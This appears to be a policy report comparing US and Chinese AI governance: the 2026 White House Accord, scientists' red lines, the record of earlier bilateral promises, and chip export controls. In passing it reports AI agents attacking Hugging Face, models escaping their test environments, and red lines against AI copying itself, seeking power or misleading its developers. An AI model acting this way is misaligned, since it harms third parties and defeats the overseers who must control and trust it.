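Chinese officials can worry about rumours this year and runaway models later, but how they rank these fears matters when time is short. If a session of the AI Dialogue lasts a day, as the Geneva talks did, an American team that wants to discuss biological weapons could spend the morning discussing deepfakes instead.

### What American companies owe under the Accord

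The closest American counterpart to the Chinese company commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* instead calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both governments therefore use the word "responsibility" for frontier AI.

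Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company is supposed to set up four layers of control. Its staff monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, and watch for dangers from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor makes an independent assessment. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

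The Accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31. They have until January 31, 2027, to put in place minimum standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have a standard to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

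Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public. A company that skipped its audit would answer first to its own directors. The Accord's text allows that Congress or regulators might one day turn the measures into law.

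People harmed by AI in the United States can also sue. OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. If they win, American developers will have to assume they are liable for what their models do unsupervised. This would settle who is to blame more clearly than any of the governance documents do, at least for victims who can sue in an American court.

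The Chinese commentator Zhong Yan (2026) drew a different lesson from the same attack. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, published on *Qiushi*'s website, asks who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. It urges leading companies everywhere to install guardrails, but unlike the plaintiffs in California, who blame a company, it blames American policy for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety. If an American official apologised through the incident channel for a company's mistake, Beijing might take the apology as an admission about American policy.

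The Accord's list of dangers is also narrower than China's, and it deliberately leaves out false information. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation from its guide to AI risks, and directed CAISI to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. A Chinese model's refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown would therefore satisfy a Chinese regulator but count against the model in American tests.

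On frontier models, the Accord and the Chinese company commitments are much closer. Both call for internal safety teams and for checks on what models can do. The Accord goes further by also calling for outside auditors and board committees, but only six companies signed it, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft was among them. If the two governments want a modest start, they could ask a Chinese signatory and an American one to explain to each other what their safety teams do, which wouldn't require the companies to agree first on what "super intelligence" means.

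### A count of shared topics

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of the two countries' documents. They collected more than 40 AI policies and corporate governance documents from the United States and China and read them in the original languages. They coded the documents using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that researchers at Georgetown University maintain, to compare which risks the documents raise and which methods of governing AI they favour.

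The study found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects. Documents from both countries expressed concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems. Both sides wanted a wide range of groups to take part in governing AI and expected AI itself to help improve safety. The overlap was weaker on other subjects, so the study supports talks on selected subjects but not the claim that the two countries agree about AI in general.

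Shared categories are useful for choosing an agenda, since a diplomat can propose a session on reliability without having to persuade the other side that reliability matters. But a shared category can contain different duties. In China, "transparency" often means that a company files details of its algorithm with a regulator, while in the United States it more often means publishing information for customers, investors and journalists. A researcher classifying documents could reasonably put both under the same heading, and two negotiators could agree to "improve transparency" while each expected something the other did not intend to provide.

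The study also came out in the spring of 2025, before the AI Action Plan, version 2.0 of the Chinese Framework and the Accord. American policy in particular has changed since then. The two countries' documents may now be further apart on false information and closer on hacking by AI agents, though nobody appears to have repeated the count.

Comparing documents cannot show whether anyone follows them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI and other companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models. Yet according to Duball's summary of a New York Times article, staff concerns about security went unheeded months before the Hugging Face attack, and executives had pressed for faster testing.

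Governments also leave out of their texts what they would rather not discuss. A government that plans to use AI to break into its rival's networks is unlikely to say so in a safety framework, so its silence does not rule out such plans. It may also warn about AI-enabled hacking without intending to give up hacking itself. Washington and Beijing would need some way to observe each other's conduct before they could infer much about intentions from agreement on paper.

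### Who signed what

Signatures are another measure of agreement. Since 2023, countries have issued joint texts on civilian AI at four summits, and the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on the subject in 2024.

| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | Led the drafting | Co-sponsored |
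| Seoul Declaration, by national leaders | May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| UN resolution on building AI capacity | July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led the drafting |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

Both countries backed four of the seven texts. Of those four, only the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit in Britain, deals mainly with the dangers of frontier models. Its signatories warned of serious and even catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental. They agreed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making their systems safe. This is probably the closest the two governments have come to a common statement of responsibility, and it places the duty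 on companies. The declaration says little about what a government must do if a company fails.

The agreement at Bletchley did not last. China sent a representative to the ministers' session in Seoul six months later but did not sign the statement. At the Paris summit, the United States refused to sign, after Vice President JD Vance had criticised heavy regulation of AI. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vance had tried to shift the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

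Both countries signed again in New Delhi, but the text was less demanding. The American technology news site MeriTalk contrasts Bletchley's 28 signatories and heavy focus on safety with the New Delhi text, which stresses security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. This suited the Trump administration. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the American position there as rejecting global governance in favour of national "AI sovereignty". China has also long defended each state's right to choose its own rules. Both governments can sign a text that leaves them free to do as they like, even if their policies grow no closer.

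Similarly, each government could support the other's UN resolution without giving up much. They disagree more when the United Nations takes on a practical role. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI. China's Initiative calls for the UN to have a larger role.

Talk of responsibility in AI keeps spreading. Just before the Shenzhen summit, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory meetings, said that APEC members had discussed the "safe deployment and responsible application of AI", according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). The United States and China both belong to APEC. Chen announced an important consensus but did not say what an irresponsible application would be.

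### How experts have tried to settle the terms

Unofficial talks have made more progress on defining terms than official ones, partly because participants can disagree without embarrassing a government. The Track 2 dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS produced a glossary of AI terms. A shared glossary helps American and Chinese experts notice when they are using the same word for different things, which translation can easily hide.

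The problem also arises within English. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research, and the planning committee included scientists from American universities and from Tsinghua. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" in its glossary to mean showing that an AI system meets its specification. Arms control negotiators use the same word for finding out whether a country is keeping a promise, so a scientist and a diplomat could agree that "verification" is essential while having different tasks in mind.

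The same glossary defines "superintelligence" in its usual scientific sense. American and Chinese scientists had therefore accepted that meaning more than a year before the White House applied the term to AI in general. Song and colleagues say that their definitions only record how they use the words and may be no better than others.

They also looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning safety knowledge that competitors would want to share for selfish reasons. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but exchange safety information because an accident harms the whole industry. One of their examples is defining thresholds of unacceptable risk, which gives little commercial advantage to anyone. A company that explained how it had trained a model to stay below a threshold might help its competitors more.

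The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, tried to write such thresholds down. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. None should give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction, or independently carry out cyberattacks that cause serious damage. None should be able to mislead its developers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

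The red lines that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on are more precise than anything the two governments have signed, but not precise enough to enforce. Testers would have to decide what counts as "substantial" help with a weapon and how much damage is serious, so two laboratories could test the same model against the same red line and reach opposite conclusions. The list is valuable because it shows that the scientists agree on which questions to debate.

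Officials joined outside experts for the third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing on August 25, 2026, less than four weeks before the AI session in New York. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists Chinese government agencies and think tanks as participants, along with the Asia Society and others from the American side. They planned to discuss political trust, trade and cooperation on AI. The dialogue has existed since 2023 and has proposed measures before, but no public text shows what this meeting concluded about AI or whether it helped officials prepare for the September session.

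### Whether the experts' wording reached the governments

The glossaries have had no visible effect on the agreements between the two governments. The September texts contain no definitions. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, whose institute helped write the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary, was still asking the governments to hold talks on terminology.

The red lines have been slightly more successful, but their influence is hard to trace. Under the Accord, companies should make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, which resembles the scientists' line on cyberattacks. Mascellino links that wording to a more immediate cause, a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI escaped their test environments. The Accord and the Chinese Framework both cover biological and chemical weapons, as the scientists did, but governments feared those weapons long before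 anyone proposed red lines for AI. Qing Yuan's essay uses the phrase "red lines" without listing any, and Chinese politicians have used it for years about other subjects, including farmland and Taiwan.

Experts' work can also enter policy debates indirectly. Before the May summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations relied on the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that Bengio chairs, to argue that managing AI risks had become a global issue, according to aisafetychina. The institute also contended that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to lead the world towards a workable system. It thus used the report in an argument for great-power responsibility, though none of the report's wording appeared in the summit results.

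The red line on self-improvement is the hardest test, because companies now have commercial reasons to approach it. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". American companies already use their models to help build the next ones. Such work could still comply with the scientists' rule if human approval involved a real decision, but no text that both governments have endorsed requires that approval.

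## How well earlier US-China promises were kept

The United States and China have made each other promises about hacking, military encounters and trade. James Lewis's claim that none of China's past commitments really came to fruition can be tested against this record, as can the Chinese complaint that American promises do not last. Some of the promises had precise terms and could be checked against public data, while others only expressed good intentions.

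### The 2015 accord on commercial hacking

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2015, he and Barack Obama promised that their governments would not hack foreign companies to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property for the benefit of domestic companies, or knowingly help anyone else do so. This is the closest precedent for a promise about AI-enabled hacking. The accord did not cover ordinary espionage, such as the theft of security records on more than 20 million people, which the US government had disclosed that summer and American officials privately blamed on China.

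Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* lists three other parts of the agreement: timely answers to requests for help with malicious activity, joint work on norms for states, and a high-level dialogue. According to the White House fact sheet excerpted in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, by the law firm Akin Gump, each government would also act against attacks from its territory and report back on its investigations.

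The means of checking compliance were limited. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, the dialogue was to meet twice a year and review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests. Ministers could therefore find out whether officials were answering requests, but not whether the theft had stopped. To find that out, Washington relied on its own intelligence agencies and on private security companies.

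Obama said at the joint press conference that the United States did not spy for commercial gain, according to the transcript from The American Presidency Project. By his account, then, only China had to change its behavior. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that China also denied such spying and that Obama publicly questioned whether action would follow the words.

Beijing had reasons to take the promise seriously. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, and in April 2015 Obama had given himself the power to freeze hackers' property. Shortly before Xi's visit, newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate.

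### FireEye's count of break-ins

Nine months later the American security company FireEye published the best public evidence on what followed, *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted 262 successful remote entries into victims' networks since early 2013, 182 at American organisations and 80 at organisations elsewhere. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that such intrusions had fallen by 90% in two years and that China appeared to be keeping its pledge.

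But break-ins began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord, so the accord cannot have started the decline. They dropped again just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

American pressure and Xi's own effort to control his hackers both fit the timing of the decline well. The charges against the five officers came just before it. Xi took charge of a new internet security group in February 2014, punished officials who used state resources for private gain, and put the army's hackers under a new central command at the end of 2015. An analysis in Lawfare combines the two explanations, arguing that Xi learned what his subordinates were doing from American exposure, so Washington may have helped him more than it coerced him.

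The decline FireEye reported could also mean that the hackers had learned to hide, since the company could see only what its customers' networks and its own investigations revealed. Its director of threat intelligence, Laura Galante, told Fortune (2016) that it was hard to know whether intruders worked for the state or what their motives were, but that her team no longer saw data theft on the old scale. The finding is more credible because FireEye sells protection against hackers and so has little commercial reason to report that hacking has collapsed.

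The break-ins continued, and between September 2015 and June 2016 FireEye saw 13 of the groups enter corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One of them had first entered an American software company's network in 2012 and returned in 2014 to package data on navigation projects. It came back in early 2016 and opened files on the same work, but took nothing. Whether any of these break-ins violated the accord depends on whether their purpose was commercial or military, and navigation technology has both uses. FireEye conceded that it often could not tell commercial from military spying without knowing who used the data.

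### American findings of renewed theft

In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security company with hacking three firms. They said the hackers had taken satellite navigation data from one of the firms, Trimble, between December 2015 and March 2016, just after the accord. The prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the accord, and the US Trade Representative reported that China was still supporting commercial theft.

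The most detailed accusation came in December 2018, when US prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which gave the hackers access to many clients. The indictment linked the men to China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said their campaign violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the charges.

By then the Trump administration was fighting a trade war and needed evidence of Chinese theft to justify its tariffs, but Britain, Australia and other allies with no such tariffs blamed the same group. According to the indictment, the campaign had been running since at least 2014, so some theft probably continued throughout the period in which FireEye saw so little of it. FireEye may have seen less because the hacking had moved from easily detected army units to a more careful ministry.

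China seems to have kept the accord partly, and for about two years. Its incentives to comply then weakened. Obama had threatened sanctions if the theft continued, but Trump imposed broad tariffs in 2018 over many grievances, so stopping the theft alone would not have ended the tariffs. The dialogue also faded, meeting three times under Obama and once under Trump, in a new form, in October 2017.

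### Military hotlines and maritime agreements

The US and Chinese armed forces have discussed accidents for longer than the two countries have discussed AI. In January 1998 their defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular meetings on safety at sea. It contained no rules for ships or aircraft and did not oblige either side to answer a call.

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing at a Chinese base, where the authorities held them for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would not take his calls. The two militaries did not discuss the collision under the 1998 agreement until September.

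In 2014 the United States and China added two voluntary memoranda. One provided for notice of major military activities, such as new defence policies and large exercises. The other set rules of behaviour for ships that meet at sea, and a 2015 annex extended them to aircraft. Each side could easily check whether the other followed these rules, because pilots know when another aircraft comes too close and often have video of it. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China replied that the aircraft should not have been spying so near its coast.

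After Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cut off channels that included calls between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the maritime meetings. Six months later, on the day an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, refused to meet Austin in Singapore in June 2023. Washington would not lift the sanctions it had imposed on Li in 2018 over arms purchases from Russia.

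American officials usually see a hotline as a safety measure needed most when relations are bad, while Chinese officers have tended to see it as a benefit of good relations, to be withdrawn when the other side misbehaves. Some of these officers also argue that reliable crisis channels encourage American forces to take more risks near China. Beijing's silence in 2023 was therefore probably deliberate. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, kept their hotline in service through later crises.

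Military contacts resumed within weeks of the Woodside summit. The two countries' top generals spoke in December 2023, the defence policy talks took place in January 2024, and the maritime meetings restarted in April. The Pentagon later reported fewer dangerous intercepts. The 2014 rules had not changed, so the improvement probably came from a decision by the leaders.

The two militaries made the latest promise in September 2026, when they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* records an earlier American request for more kinds of communication between the forces.

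US and Chinese officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that Cynthia Carras of the Department of War and her counterpart, Senior Colonel Wang Wei, discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) describes the meeting as an exchange on avoiding miscalculation. Neither account mentions the memorandum. According to the Russian magazine Profile, the South China Morning Post reported in mid-November that the talks were moving slowly because of divisions inside the American administration.

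Routine contact has fared better. US and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 under the 1998 agreement and reviewed how the rules of behaviour had worked that year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Beijing went ahead with the session even though Washington had tightened its chip restrictions two days before it began. That is mildly encouraging, though a chip rule provokes Beijing less than a dispute over Taiwan.

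### Purchases under the Phase One trade deal

In January 2020 the first Trump administration and China signed the Phase One agreement, which paused their trade war. China made a precise promise to increase its purchases of American goods and services by a total of $200 billion above 2017 levels over 2020 and 2021, with $76.7 billion of the increase in the first year and $123.3 billion in the second, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *Bown*.

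Anyone could follow the results. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics compared China's monthly purchases of American goods with the targets, using both Chinese customs data and American export data (Bown (2021), in *US-China phase one tracker*). The phase one agreement also allowed a government that thought the other had broken its terms to impose penalties if senior officials failed to settle the complaint.

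China bought $288.8 billion of the $502.4 billion it had promised to buy from the United States, or 57%, according to Bown's final count as reported in The Jakarta Post (2022). Purchases at 2017 levels would have totaled $302.4 billion, about $14 billion more than China bought. Farm purchases were closer to the target, at 83% of the commitment, according to Mullen in *US-China trade deal a 'historic failure'*.

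The pandemic began within weeks of the signing and damaged trade everywhere. Bown accepts that this partly explains the shortfall, but he told Fortune (2020) that the target had been "a bit too aspirational" from the start. Both countries also kept most of their tariffs, which made American goods more expensive for the Chinese firms that were supposed to buy them. Bown (2022), in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, concludes that governments should not make deals they can't fulfil when something unforeseen happens.

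China did much better on another part of the same agreement, its promise to make 57 technical changes to its rules on farm imports, such as approving more American meat plants. By October 2020, American officials counted at least 50 of these as done. Chinese regulators could make the changes themselves, whereas the purchases depended on companies, prices and the pandemic.

The United States never used the penalties. The Biden administration complained about the shortfall but left the existing tariffs roughly unchanged, and the second Trump administration did not open a formal investigation until October 2025, almost four years after the deadline.

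Later purchase promises have been smaller. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, the White House said China would buy 12 million tons of soybeans by the end of the year. Bessent announced in January 2026 that China had bought them, slightly late. At the May 2026 summit, China promised to buy $17 billion of farm goods a year and 200 Boeing aircraft, according to *White House Reveals Major US-China Trade and Iran Accords, Omits Taiwan* (2026). Aircraft take years to deliver, so nobody can yet judge that promise.

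### Beijing's complaints about American promises

The oldest Chinese complaint concerns Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said that it did not seek a long-term policy of selling arms to the island, that its sales would not exceed recent levels in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually. Ten years later, during his re-election campaign, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced arms sales worth more than $11 billion, one of the largest packages ever.

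American officials reply that the promise depended on China's commitment to a peaceful solution, and that China has since built a large force facing Taiwan. President Ronald Reagan wrote this condition into a secret memorandum when the communiqué came out. A 1979 American law also provides for supplying Taiwan with defensive arms. These are serious reasons for selling weapons, but Beijing has a strong case based on the published text. The communiqué states the condition less plainly than Reagan's memorandum, and the promise was of little use to Beijing if it depended on a condition kept secret.

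The more recent complaints concern export controls. In May 2025 the two governments agreed in Geneva to suspend most of their new tariffs. Within days the US Commerce Department warned companies around the world against using Huawei's AI chips, and it soon restricted sales of chip design software to China. Beijing said this undermined the agreement. Trump in turn accused China of violating it, because Chinese officials were slow to license exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and motors. The American complaint had more basis in the agreement's text, since China had promised to suspend its recent non-tariff retaliation and the United States had promised nothing about technology. Still, both governments had made the truce harder to keep.

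The same thing happened on a larger scale in September. Negotiators met in Madrid in the middle of the month, and Trump and Xi spoke by phone on September 19. Ten days later the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. The rule affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries almost immediately, and China's commerce ministry condemned it. On October 9 Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100%.

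The tariff truce was still in force when the Commerce Department issued its September rule, but the rule broke no published promise. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Suspension of the Heightened Tariffs* (2025), which extended the truce until November 10, covered only tariffs and said that talks would continue. American officials said the rule closed a loophole that let blacklisted firms buy through subsidiaries, and the department may have acted without much thought for the negotiations. To Beijing, it looked as if Washington had negotiated while preparing another restriction. Neither explanation would make a Chinese negotiator more confident about the next agreement.

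At Busan, the presidents each suspended the new measures for a year. In September 2026 they extended the truce by two months, according to the Associated Press, while the White House was still pressing China to return rare earth shipments to levels it considered appropriate. Both governments have kept most of this bargain so far. Analysts who spoke to CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the November chip restrictions as a new test of it.

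### Which promises held

| Promise | Means of checking | What followed | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large or lasting arms sales to Taiwan (1982) | Public sales notices | Sales continued and grew | China's military build-up changed the conditions |
| Military consultation and rules of behaviour (1998, 2014) | Pilots' and sailors' own records | Regular meetings, but silence in several crises | Beijing withheld contact on purpose |
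| No commercial cyber theft (2015) | Intelligence and private security firms | Fewer known break-ins, then findings of theft | The fall began earlier, and hackers may have hidden better |
| Extra purchases under Phase One (2020) | Trade statistics | 57% of the total | The pandemic and an unrealistic target |
| Farm import rules under Phase One (2020) | Published rules and licences | At least 50 of 57 done within a year | China wanted some of the food anyway |
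| Suspension of new trade measures (2025) | Each side's published rules | Mostly kept for a year | Either side could retaliate at once |

Lewis is wrong that none of China's commitments had any effect, since Chinese regulators changed the farm rules and Chinese hacking of American companies fell for a time. The events of 2001 and 2023 are evidence against assuming that an agreed channel will work in a crisis.

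These cases cannot show how likely the next promise is to be kept. If two of five promises had been kept, and all five were alike and independent of each other, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would still run from about 5% to 85%. But the promises differ in subject, decade and leaders, and the share counted as kept depends on which cases are chosen. Interested parties also did much of the judging about which promises were kept.

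A clear definition of a breach helped outsiders notice one, but the Phase One trade deal shows that it doesn't produce compliance by itself. By contrast, on the day of the cyber accord, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but nobody had defined "militarise". China later put missiles there and called them defensive, so the two governments have argued about the word ever since.

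Penalties for breaking a promise seem to matter more. Chinese hacking fell while the United States was charging Chinese officers and preparing sanctions, and the Busan truce has held while each side could restore its restrictions within days. The Phase One agreement included penalties, but no American president used them. The military agreements had no penalties, and China cut off contact to punish the United States.

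Having named officials with authority on each side also helped, but only when their leaders wanted them to talk. American cabinet members and China's public security minister led the cyber dialogue, and Bessent and He Lifeng have kept the trade truce going through several disputes. But in February 2023, China declined Austin's request for a call with his counterpart, even though he knew whom to contact.

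The farm rules also suggest that a government should promise only what its own officials can deliver. For AI, Beijing or Washington could more safely promise to test models before release than that no company's model will ever cause harm abroad. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the planned incident channel fall short of most of these standards.

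## Whether cooperation can survive chip controls and the race for better models

The two governments talk about AI safety while restricting each other's access to chips and models. Each justifies most of its restrictions on security grounds, but the other usually sees them as attempts to win the race. In September 2026, American negotiators tried to protect the safety talks by keeping chips off the agenda.

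### American chip controls since October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and equipment for making advanced chips. American officials said China was using such technology to develop weapons and for surveillance. But three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that in certain technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". China's government has called the controls an attempt to contain its development, and Sullivan's statement is good evidence for that claim.

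Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that stayed just within the limits. Its H800 exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the version Nvidia sold elsewhere. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model. Washington rewrote the limits in October 2023 to cover the H800. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, which the Trump administration blocked in April 2025 and allowed again in July.

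After meeting Xi in Busan, Trump went further and said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip for training and running advanced models, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In January 2026 his administration began considering export applications case by case, subject to security conditions.

### The chips that Beijing held back

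By September 2026 Beijing had become the main obstacle to these sales. About ten Chinese companies had American approval to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Chinese customs were still blocking the chips, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Small batches did get through, though in July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each by August, but it puts the American limit at 100,000 per company.

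AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. That is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended on October 25, which would cover only 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. The stock in Hong Kong may include chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold, or the estimate may be too high. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China.

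China's government wants to protect its own chipmakers and depend less on American technology. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should prefer Chinese processors for running them. Chinese companies clearly wanted more. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. The government is probably serious about self-reliance, since it is leaving its leading AI companies short of chips.

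Some American officials drew the same conclusion. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. The Trump administration had given Beijing reason to worry about dependence in July 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim of selling China weaker chips was to get its developers addicted to American technology.

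Beijing has turned down most of the H200s on offer, which reduces the chip's value as a bargaining tool and makes it less likely that negotiators will trade it for vague promises on safety, as American sceptics fear. Beijing may still make concessions for the newer chips or manufacturing equipment that Washington withholds.

### The restrictions of November 2026

Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. According to Deccan Chronicle, Beijing encouraged them to keep their H200s outside the mainland. The US Commerce Department moved against such arrangements with a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The department filed the rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).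 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the day it took effect.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The department exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Unless the customer is an American company, exporters also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the department considers likely smuggling routes. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a never-enforced plan from Biden's last days in office to ration chips worldwide.

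The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is needed because China could use rented chips to train models that help it develop weapons, spy or spread disinformation. The exemption for recommender systems supports this explanation, since a rule meant only to hurt Chinese business would not have spared online shops. But most of the other models that Chinese companies train on rented chips are for civilian use, and the rule makes those harder to build too.

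A week later the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. They now need a licence for anything covered by American export rules, and the department will normally refuse one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. The department did not say that any of them had diverted chips. Three of the seven carry the name of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* reports that another, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba.

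The United States has good reason to list companies based on risk, because smuggled chips are hard to recover. But a company can't easily disprove a prediction about what it will do, and Beijing can say the company is being punished without having committed an offence. Methods for tracking chips might eventually let Washington rely on evidence of where the chips are instead.

### Accusations of copying

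American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers and any accompanying reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Distillation is a standard way for companies to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model when its terms of service forbid it.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Anthropic argued that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and that because copying on this scale requires a lot of computing power,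 it is a further reason to restrict chips.

DeepSeek's researchers have written that they did not deliberately train on OpenAI's outputs, though their model may have absorbed some from the public web. Chinese commentators also accuse American companies of hypocrisy for training on other people's writing without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The American companies' conduct doesn't excuse fraudulent accounts, but it makes their complaint look less principled.

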